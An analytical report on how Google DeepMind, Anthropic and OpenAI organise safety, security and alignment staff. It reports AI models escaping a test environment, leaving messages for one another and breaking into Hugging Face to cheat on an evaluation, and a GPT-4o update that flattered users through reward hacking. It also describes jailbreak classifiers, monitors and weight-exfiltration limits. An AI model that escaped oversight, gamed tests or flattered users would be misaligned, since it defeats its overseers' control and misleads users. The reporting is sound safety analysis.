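The fear of losing access deserves to be taken seriously, because testers need to know about changes before a model is finished. If developers give Gemini a new tool for designing laboratory experiments, for example, the people testing for biological risk have to hear about it early enough to write a new test. Shah and Farquhar's team also needed early notice when it helped add probes to Gemini. Probes are small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and the team found them complex to add because the change affected so many of Google's systems. The team started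 early enough only because it had learned from the company's frontier safety work that such protections would be needed.

On the other hand, Shah and Farquhar also describe risk assessments that combined the work of many teams across Google, and a joint project with Google's security staff to monitor AI agents inside the company. People in different divisions can evidently work together when a shared process requires it. Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns* reports that the transferred team would keep its access to DeepMind's computing resources. This access would let the team run tests, but it would not get its members into meetings about the next model.

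### Whether the alignment team stayed

Daily News also reports that safety teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security would remain in DeepMind. The report is a brief second-hand summary and does not name the alignment team, but other evidence is consistent with it. Descriptions of the transferred team mention weapons testing and the effects of chatbots on users, but not misalignment, interpretability or the oversight of more capable models, which are the alignment team's main subjects. Weeks before the transfer, *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) advertised Google DeepMind jobs in all of the alignment team's areas.

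The alignment researchers therefore almost certainly stayed, although Google is not known to have confirmed this by naming the team. As a result, Google put much of its misalignment research under a different senior executive from some of its misuse testing. The split was incomplete because Frontier Safety, which began inside the alignment team, also assesses misuse.

Little is publicly known about what has happened since September. In November, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that frustration was growing among DeepMind employees in London over legally binding limits on what they could tell the public. His report is about the laboratory rather than the team that had left it, but such limits make it harder for outsiders to learn whether the transfer has affected anyone's work. By early December, Google had not published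 a comparison of the team's testing before and after the move.

### Who reported to whom

Each arrow in the table points to the next manager or division up. The dates show when an arrangement began or, where marked "by", when it was already in place.

| Date | Staff | Reporting line |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Responsible AI teams | Marian Croak → Jeff Dean, head of research → Sundar Pichai |
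| April 2023 | Responsible AI teams | Google Research → James Manyika → Pichai |
| By 2023 | Responsible Innovation | Jen Gennai → Office of Compliance and Integrity → global affairs → Pichai |
| January 2024 | Most of Responsible Innovation | Trust and safety → global affairs → Pichai |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams from Research | Google DeepMind → Demis Hassabis → Pichai |
| By August 2024 | Alignment team | Anca Dragan → Google DeepMind → Hassabis → Pichai |
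| August 2026 | All teams in Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu → Pichai |
| September 2026 | About 90 AI responsibility staff | Global affairs → Pichai |

The table shows how teams moved, but individuals are harder to trace. DeepMind already had its own responsibility staff before April 2024, and Google has not published how many people came from Research or how many of those people were among the 90 who left in 2026. Some people may have moved both times.

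### Closer to the models, then closer to each other

Google used the word "closer" to justify both transfers. In 2024 it wanted responsible AI staff closer to where it built its models, and in 2026 it wanted responsibility teams closer to one another. Both aims are sensible, but a company usually has to give up some of one to get more of the other. In his 2024 memo, Pichai pursued both by moving some staff to the laboratory and others to a central team.

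The two explanations are hard to reconcile, though. If people who look for a model's faults work better beside its developers, moving 90 of them away has a drawback. In the statement the Journal quoted, Google did not mention that drawback or argue that circumstances had changed, although it could have. By 2026 it used Gemini throughout its products, many more teams worked on safety, and a shared process for assessing severe risks reached across the company. A group serving all of Google could have a good reason to sit outside any one part of it.

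There is also an argument for the move that the staff did not mention in their objections. If they had stayed, they would have worked under Kavukcuoglu, who was responsible for getting Gemini models and the Gemini app to users quickly. An executive outside the laboratory has less to lose from a delayed launch and could in principle defend an unwelcome finding more freely.

Global affairs is an awkward choice for that purpose. Its executives speak for Google to legislators and regulators, so they have their own reasons to prefer reassuring results. A finding that a model could help someone make a biological weapon is equally inconvenient to a laboratory that wants to release the model and to lobbyists arguing against stricter rules for such models. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, in the legal department, faces a similar conflict.

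The staff's fears about access and independence therefore call for different safeguards. Google could protect access by guaranteeing that testers see each new model a fixed time before launch. It could protect independence by letting them take a serious finding to someone outside both the laboratory and global affairs. The 2024 memo and the quoted 2026 statement included neither safeguard, and didn't identify anyone who could hold back a launch on the team's advice.

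## Security joins misuse and alignment work, 2023–2026

A company can also get its safety staff to work together without changing whom they report to. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the duties of several teams to the same test results. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework that December, and Google published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

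Under these frontier safety policies, a single finding can create work for several departments. If evaluators find that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the misuse team has to block such requests, the security team has to guard the weights, and senior executives have to decide whether the protections are good enough. At AI laboratories, the misuse team does much of what trust and safety staff do elsewhere. Its work and the security team's depend on each other, because filters do not stop a thief who has copied the weights, and guarding the weights achieves little if any customer can get the same help from the chatbot.

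The policies began as voluntary promises. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them.

### Which capabilities trigger which duties

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (revised April 2025) and Google's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version). The policies assign most duties to the company as a whole, so the table sorts the duties by the kind of team that would usually carry them out.

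| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities covered** | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by a misaligned model; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
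| **Misuse team** | Keep filters at least as strong as those of May 2025 | Have safeguards working before the release of a model rated "high" | Make a documented case that release is safe |
| **Security team** | Maintain the 2025 protections and work toward published goals | Protect the weights of a "high" model more strongly | Match the protection of the weights to the capability |
| **Alignment team** | Report whether models could and would commit sabotage | Show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm | Monitor a model's reasoning once it might undermine human control |
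| **Who decides** | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Senior leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Internal review councils |

The companies disagree about which risks belong on the list. OpenAI scored persuasion in its first framework but left it to ordinary product rules in the 2025 revision. Five months later, Google added harmful manipulation. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. None of the three policies covers unfairness, so responsible AI staff have almost no part in them.

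The policies also differ on when the duties begin. OpenAI requires safeguards during development only for a model rated "critical", the highest level, and focuses on release for other models. In 2025, Google extended its reviews to some large-scale internal uses. Anthropic promises to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models. A company can therefore use a model internally for some time before the strictest rules apply to it.

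### The tests behind ASL-3

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is the best-documented case of such a policy in use. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) graded protections by AI Safety Level (ASL). All earlier models had the baseline, ASL-2. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

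The Frontier Red Team, which tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, examined versions of Opus 4 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4, throughout their training. Some versions had no training to refuse harmful requests. Most of the tests could only rule danger out: a low score showed that a model was below the threshold, but a high one didn't prove that it had crossed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) gives these results, among others:

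| Test | Line set by Anthropic | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in people's plans for obtaining a biological weapon | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| First long virology task | Below 0.50 rules out concern; above 0.80 supports it | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Second long virology task | Same | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | More than 80% of 33 | 17 | 17 |

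For the first test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about two and a half times as much. That was below the acceptable limit of 2.8 times. But each average had a margin of 13 percentage points, so at the extremes the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50/38) or as high as 6.3 (76/12). The test couldn't settle the matter because the true ratio could be above or below both limits.

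The other evidence was also mixed. Outside specialists thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of obtaining a weapon, but it still made mistakes that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Every plan in the trial contained a critical failure. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) considered the more basic question of whether such tests measure real danger. Anthropic conceded that it did not know how far help with a written plan would carry over to laboratory work.

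The Frontier Red Team wrote up its findings, and a separate group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, criticised the report. Both documents went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, and to the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The two chose ASL-3 for Opus 4 and ASL-2 for Sonnet 4. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, received the test results but did not make the decision.

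Anthropic described the choice as a precaution, since it had not determined that Opus 4 needed the stronger protections. It had begun preparing them after its previous model, so the precaution did not require a long delay. The case illustrates the procedure well, but it is a weak test because Anthropic did not have to hold back a finished model for months while a rival released one.

### What the misuse and security teams had to do

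Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets out two separate jobs. The misuse team had to stop people from getting sustained help with weapons. It did not try to block every alarming fact, because a chemical formula from a textbook is little help on its own. The team was mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, which are methods that reliably get past a model's restrictions across many questions.

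The main defence was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. Staff first described forbidden uses, acceptable uses close to the danger, and plainly harmless uses. They then had a model write many examples of each and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Slower monitors looked for what the classifiers missed. Outsiders could earn rewards for finding jailbreaks, and vetted researchers could apply for exemptions.

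The classifiers blocked every harmful answer when Anthropic reran its biology prompts. Attacks on the classifiers, including those made through the reward programme, still revealed a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic said it could fix.

Anthropic's security team had to protect the model weights from theft, and its new protections were part of a set of more than 100. Employees who needed access to the weights now had to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and this access was temporary. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. For example, if the weights took up 1,000 gigabytes and at most 5 gigabytes could leave each hour, copying them would take 200 hours, or more than eight days, which would give staff time to notice. By then, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related jobs, just within the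 5–10% the company had expected to need.

The standard covered threats from criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary employees, but not from governments that specifically targeted Anthropic. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders", whom it defined as people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Before then, the only insiders it had excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state.

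Anthropic called this a minor revision, but the standard no longer covered theft by the employees best placed to steal a model. The change came shortly before the company had to show that it met the standard. The second approval and the limit on outgoing data would still hinder such an employee, but Anthropic no longer had to show that these controls were enough.

### Anthropic's teams and the 2026 rewrite

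Anthropic divides the work among four main groups. Safeguards builds protections into products and maintains the rules for users. It works with a research team that, according to Anthropic, develops ways to monitor models "for model misuse and misalignment", so one team already covers both subjects. Alignment Science studies risks from the models themselves and how to make future models behave well. The security department guards against theft and tampering. The Frontier Red Team studies what the models can do, particularly in cyberattacks, biology and autonomous systems, which Anthropic considers national security concerns.

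In March 2026 Anthropic moved the Frontier Red Team and two other teams into a new Anthropic Institute under co-founder Jack Clark, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). The Frontier Red Team, whose findings had led to ASL-3, now belonged to a unit that studies AI's risks for the public. Under Anthropic's policy, internal experts draft its risk assessments, but the policy does not specify which team they come from.

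The policy itself had changed a month earlier. According to GovAI, the first version committed Anthropic to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic (2026) replaced that arrangement on 24 February. The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic promises only the first.

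Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on every developer. If only the careful ones stop, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its own requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

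The argument is reasonable, but the new policy weakens the staff who enforce it. A security chief who wanted more time could previously point to a fixed requirement, but executives can now reply that a competitor would go ahead anyway. Anthropic added checks for that situation. It must publish a risk report every three to six months, and the board and the trust must approve the report if a decision to proceed rests largely on what rivals are doing. Outside review is required only in some cases, although the trust can ask for it.

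Anthropic now also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with dates. It calls the roadmap a "forcing function" because many of the goals need people to cooperate "across reporting lines". Progress was uneven by October 2026. Anthropic had met one safeguards goal early, with an automated system that matched or beat the best human attackers in all 24 comparisons. In security, it said it had broadly achieved its goals for two experimental projects, while a wider effort to strengthen its internal systems was due by July 2027. It had retired its alignment goal and was still considering what should replace it.

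But alignment work was becoming harder to leave out of the procedure. Anthropic's older policy required a formal case about misalignment only once a model could automate AI research to a certain degree. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that threshold, but admitted that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

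### The safety institutes change their names

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced that the UK's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, would be renamed the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". He listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

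Kyle called the institute's rebranding "the logical next step" in responsible AI development, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*. His department's announcement (DSIT, 2025) connected the institute's work with both economic growth and national security. Ministers denied that they were forgetting longer-term dangers. A statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) described the country as alert to today's security risks and "also aware of the risks of tomorrow".

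Critics thought the institute was becoming narrower and more military. AI Now, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, cited the institute's new partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. It thought the government was turning toward using AI in defence, and warned that such systems have security weaknesses. Jackson (2025), in *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, interpreted the change as a move away from addressing AI's harms to society.

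In June 2025, the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that the centre would help American companies innovate.

Both institutes continued testing after they were renamed. Anthropic reported that they had examined several versions of its classifiers and found weaknesses, which it then fixed. The institutes kept the work on misuse and security that AI companies most wanted from them. Britain cut back most on the subjects that responsible AI teams handled, which the companies' own frontier safety policies had also left out.

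### Intruder, insider or misaligned model

Security staff traditionally distinguish intruders, who break into a system, from insiders, who abuse access they were given. AI agents don't fit this division well, because a company gives an agent a password and a job, as it would an employee, but the agent may then get into systems nobody meant it to use.

If a coding agent at an AI laboratory sends a large file to an outside server, the log could look much the same under four different explanations. A hacker may have stolen the agent's password, or an employee may have told the agent to send the file. The agent may also have read a hidden instruction on a web page, or worked out that sending the file would help it finish its task.

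Whoever is on duty should cut the connection whatever the cause. After that, the company would need new passwords in the first case, a disciplinary hearing in the second, better screening of what agents read in the third, and a change in training in the fourth. A security team can replace the passwords alone, but it probably can't change the training, and it may not recognise that the training needs to change.

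In its policy, Anthropic recommends four measures against sabotage by a misaligned model: restricting what the model can access, reviewing the code it writes, monitoring what it does, and gathering evidence that it has no tendency to deceive. The first three are familiar security measures. Only the fourth requires alignment research, and the others offer some protection even if that research is wrong.

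Anthropic also plans to keep central records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by "insiders (both human and AI)". An AI agent that helps train new models has much the same access as the sophisticated insiders whom the company had excluded from the scope of its ASL-3 protections a year earlier.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's models did something these policies describe as a future danger when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent was responsible, but it did not know which model was involved, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Five days later OpenAI announced that the models were its own.

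OpenAI had been testing the cyberattack capabilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release. It ran the tests in an isolated environment and turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do. The models escaped the environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the tests, and attacked it to get them. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, reported that the models did this to cheat on the evaluation.

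OpenAI had received several warnings. Its later technical report allows a rough reconstruction:

- **May.** During ordinary training tasks, some agents tried to get around limits on their internet access and began leaving messages for one another. An internal team saw some of this late in the month.
- **27 June.** A security alert led responders to a cyberattack test whose agents were exchanging messages. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
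- **5 July.** After an internal service failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They closed the gaps they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July.
- **8–13 July.** Agents reached the internet again by another route and broke into Hugging Face.
- **19–20 July.** A new alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected its own models with the attack.

OpenAI wrote that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages. The responders on 5 July did sensible security work. They found the weakness, repaired it and told the software's maker. But the repair closed only one way out, and the agents soon found another. It also left open why the agents kept looking for ways out, which is a question for alignment researchers.

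The incident concerned almost every kind of safety staff at OpenAI. Security staff had to contain the agents and trace what they had done. Testers had to reconsider how to measure a dangerous ability without letting a model use it. Alignment researchers had to explain the cheating, and found that training had sometimes rewarded it. One agent had received full credit after copying a hidden answer into its work. Post-training staff then had to change those rewards. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the misuse filters that would have flagged the activity. Trust and safety staff had nobody to ban because no user had broken a rule.

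OpenAI's description of the incident changed as the company learned more. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced the incident under the heading "Security" and called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". The technical report drew separate lessons for security and for alignment, and attributed the incident to misaligned behaviour in a rare combination of circumstances. OpenAI concluded that new kinds of agent behaviour "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories".

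The word "rare" is hard to reconcile with the company's own timeline. The full attack was new, but two months earlier, in May, an agent doing ordinary work had also tried to break through its limits. It was filling in a spreadsheet, and the task depended on files it could not open.

Some of the changes that followed were technical. OpenAI isolated its research systems more thoroughly from the internet, shut down the research model, and extended automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing. It calculated that the new monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made the calculation. It also asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour.

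The changes to procedure may matter as much. OpenAI's plan for AI safety incidents will now include misalignment and specify which teams must take part and who can stop an experiment. Severe alerts go to staff at any hour. In June, staff had looked at a real warning and let the test continue. Under the new rule, the safety, security and research staff on call are supposed to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

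The incident also exposed a gap in OpenAI's frontier safety policy, which focuses on what a model must pass before release. The model that did most of the damage was never going to be released, and the attack began during testing, so better pre-launch tests would not have helped Hugging Face.

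## OpenAI moves safety under research, 2025–2026

A milder fault had involved several OpenAI teams fifteen months before the Hugging Face break-in. On 25 April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users. It praised their poor ideas, encouraged their anger and, in one widely shared reply, congratulated a user for stopping medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

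The fault gave security staff and abuse investigators nobody to pursue. But it mattered to the trust and safety staff who thought about users in distress, and to the product managers who had approved a version that people seemed to like. Alignment researchers could recognise it as reward hacking, since a model trained to win approval had learned an easy way to get it.

### How the update passed its tests

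OpenAI published a review of the episode a week after the release. The company trains its models on several reward signals. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed this had weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

A simplified version of the sum shows how that can happen. If *m* is an answer's main score, *c* is its score from clicks, and *w* is the weight given to clicks, the total reward is:

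*R* = *m* + *w* × *c*

Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on clicks, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If clicks are given a weight of 0.2, the honest answer scores higher overall, 8.8 to 7.8. If the weight is 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, 10.5 to 10, and training pushes the model toward flattery even though nobody intended it.

The update did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for direct harm by a malicious user, and none of the launch tests measured flattery. However, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the test and trial results were good, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to treat faults such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to stop a launch, even when it could not measure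 them.

The episode supports two different remedies. One is to embed specialists in research, since a specialist in model flattery who worked beside the people changing the reward might have objected before they trained the model. The other is to give expert testers more authority. They noticed the problem in time, but OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers, and sitting closer to the developers would not have given the testers more authority. Over the following year and a half, OpenAI did much more to move its safety staff closer to research than to strengthen the testers' authority.

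### Model Behavior joins post-training

OpenAI's Model Behavior team, a group of about 14 researchers, had shaped the personality of the company's models since GPT-4 and also worked on flattery and political bias. In August 2025 Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo seen by TechCrunch that the team would join the larger post-training group and report to its leader, Max Schwarzer. Post-training turns a newly trained model into a usable product. Joanne Jang, the founder of Model Behavior, left the team to start a group working on new ways for people to use AI.

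Chen wanted the team's work closer to core model development. This made sense after the GPT-4o episode, because teams adjust rewards during post-training. The researchers stayed together but lost their separate leader, and reported instead to a manager who was also responsible for improving and finishing the models.

A second team, model policy, worked on related problems outside that group and under a different manager, so both teams dealt with lonely users who grew attached to a flattering chatbot. Model policy led important parts of OpenAI's safety research, including how ChatGPT responds to users in a mental health crisis, according to WIRED's *A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT’s Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI*. When its head, Andrea Vallone, prepared to leave at the end of 2025, OpenAI said her team would report directly to Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, while it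 looked for a replacement.

### Mission Alignment and the question of succession

In February 2026 OpenAI closed Mission Alignment, a much smaller group. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved all seven members to other teams. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, put the number at six or seven and reported that they would do similar work. Joshua Achiam, who had led the team, became OpenAI's "chief futurist". He left the company five months later, after nine years there.

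News reports have often described Mission Alignment as a replacement for Superalignment, the team OpenAI dissolved in May 2024. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls Mission Alignment Superalignment's successor, and Gizmodo wrote that it seemed to have been one. The dates make this plausible, since Sam Altman announced Achiam's appointment in September 2024, four months after Superalignment closed.

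The two teams had different jobs, though. Superalignment did technical research, whereas Platformer describes Mission Alignment's purpose as promoting the company's stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. When Altman announced Achiam's appointment, he described the job as working across the company to get its parts and its culture right. The team was concerned with whether OpenAI was aligned with its mission, rather than whether a model is aligned with its developers' aims.

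Ropek quotes a company description of Mission Alignment that sounds closer to technical research, about keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". But the team's seven people could hardly have continued the programme of Superalignment, which had about 25 when it closed. OpenAI also kept a separate alignment team, which Mia Glaese led by 2026. That team is a much more plausible successor to Superalignment. Mission Alignment was more like AGI Readiness, which was also an advisory team.

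In February 2026, OpenAI dispersed a small group that had a common leader and was paid to ask whether the company as a whole was keeping to its purpose. OpenAI's alignment research continued, which affects how serious the closure was. The group had no product to improve and no test to run before a launch, so the company could close it without delaying anything.

### The July 2026 merger

In July OpenAI changed the management of its much larger safety organisation. Maxwell Zeff wrote in Wired that Heidecke was leaving and that the safety teams would report to Glaese, whose title changed from vice president of research and head of alignment to vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Glaese now managed most of the work that OpenAI had divided among three groups in 2023.

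Glaese's title had a precedent. Lilian Weng was vice president of research and safety in 2024, before Heidecke took over safety systems, though The Next Web describes Glaese's role as newly created. According to the same article, the merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. The company seems to have returned to an earlier arrangement, although Glaese's responsibilities may be wider than Weng's were.

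Chen gave his reasons in a memo to staff. He wrote that OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them sooner, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told Wired that the company wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

That is a good reason to bring the teams together. Suppose a model finishes training on Monday and the company wants to release it on Friday, but the test for biological weapons takes two weeks. A safety team that learns of the schedule on Monday can only ask for a delay. An executive who runs both research and safety can plan for the test months ahead, or have staff develop a shorter one during training.

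The same executive also has to decide what happens when the planning fails. Critics cited by The Next Web argue that a safety team inside research is less independent and has less power to delay a product. If Glaese decides in the example that a shorter test is good enough, the disagreement may end without anyone above her hearing about it. Separate leaders for research and safety would have to take an unresolved dispute to someone senior to both. Chen's argument about speed strengthens this objection, because the two aims conflict more often when schedules are tighter.

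Several senior people left OpenAI around the time of the change. Achiam had told colleagues only days earlier that he was leaving. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, also left in July. The head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August after less than a year. An unnamed source told Axios that the summer's executive departures were an overdue removal of underperforming leaders, but those departures also included a chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer, so the remark is weak evidence about the safety staff in particular.

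Few outsiders know why Heidecke left. Gizmodo joked about the turnover among OpenAI's safety leaders but conceded that there was no direct evidence that the company had been removing safety checks to release products faster. Its more generous explanation was that the industry is young and the points at which a model needs checking keep changing. Wired reported the merger before OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI did not present the merger as a response to that attack. However, OpenAI had just released GPT-5.6 and, according to Zeff, acknowledged that the model showed concerning kinds of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models.

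### Whether OpenAI disbanded Preparedness

The merger left open what would happen to Preparedness, the team that tests models for catastrophic risks. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that the team's second head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the job in April 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead the work. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted in July that the company still had a head of preparedness.

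In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, soon after announcing the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Engadget changed the headline of *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and apologised for the earlier version. Constantin noted in an update to her article that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

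The two sides agree about most of what happened. Work on catastrophic risk continues, and senior staff now lead it by subject. The Financial Times mentioned biology and cybersecurity, while OpenAI listed leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, the three categories in its April 2025 frontier safety policy. Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job. Engadget understood that Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness, and he moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

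Accounts differ on whether those subject leaders still form a team. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI gave the duties to people in other existing teams. OpenAI says that all the leaders report to Jain, and Engadget understood that only the team's head had changed. OpenAI had not previously named the executive in charge of the work, according to Constantin, so outsiders could not check the newspaper's account against an earlier public statement.

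Knowing whether anyone below Jain is responsible for catastrophic risk as a whole would clear up much of the dispute. The three leaders all report to her, so OpenAI has not strictly dispersed the team, but she also manages the rest of safety systems, including work on current products. If nobody below her has that responsibility, the Financial Times can be right that the old team has gone, even though OpenAI can truthfully deny abolishing it.

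Some dangers don't fit within a single subject, such as the Hugging Face attack, a break-in carried out to cheat on a test. A leader for cybersecurity might measure how well models can break into a computer, and a leader for self-improvement might measure whether they can do AI research, but someone still has to consider whether a model with both abilities could break out of a test and interfere with its own training. A head of preparedness would have had this job by default. Under the new arrangement, it belongs to Jain or the Safety Advisory Group, unless OpenAI has assigned it to somebody else.

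OpenAI described the reorganization as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. Greg Brockman, its president, said that more capable technology needed stronger safeguards and that the changes would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. A biology specialist who works every day with other biology testers may well produce better tests. But Brockman's reason does not explain why the specialists no longer needed their own leader, since OpenAI could have integrated them with research and kept one.

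### The dismissal of three safety researchers

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's safety staff also had to work much more closely with outsiders, including investigators from METR. Outside review requires employees to share sensitive information, but OpenAI's confidentiality rules restrict what they can share. This conflict became public in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

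Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni also took part in it. Both worked on monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, and a week later the three published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

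OpenAI accused the researchers of mishandling information, saying in a public statement that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The company did not specify the violations. It called the dismissals a matter of trust and said they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

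The researchers' own explanations differ from one another:

| Researcher | Conduct in dispute | The researcher's account |
|---|---|---|
| **Korbak** | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing |
| **Balesni** | Contacts with people outside OpenAI about monitorability | Managers knew of the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents |
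| **Wang** | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the accident within minutes |

Korbak says OpenAI gave him this reason in conversation but never in writing. Forlini reports that the company did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

Wang's case does not seem to involve outside review, so a dispute over METR cannot by itself explain all three dismissals. Balesni nevertheless believes that all three lost their jobs for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". That is his inference, and OpenAI may have had a different complaint against each of them, or it may have looked for violations among people whose work had become inconvenient. OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders cannot compare these cases with how it treated other employees who broke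 the same rules.

#### Clear policies or unsettled ones

The main factual disagreement is whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues call the Hugging Face investigation unprecedented and say the company was developing its internal policies in real time. Both could be accurate, because a general rule against sharing confidential material can be clear even if nobody has settled how it applies to an investigator the company invited in.

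METR might ask why a model kept trying to escape its test environment when an honest answer depends on an unreleased training method. If a researcher withholds the method, METR may be unable to judge the explanation, but describing it would give a trade secret to an outsider. A security team would normally want someone to approve that disclosure first, and if approval took three weeks, the investigation could end before it came. The company needs a rule that states who can approve the disclosure and how quickly they must answer.

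OpenAI had more reason to be cautious about Balesni's work. He was helping to arrange commitments among AI companies to keep their models monitorable, which meant talking to people outside OpenAI about a subject close to the design of its next models. According to Korbak and colleagues, he coordinated with board members and senior executives and kept his managers informed. If so, OpenAI knew about the contacts in general, though it could still have objected to particular documents.

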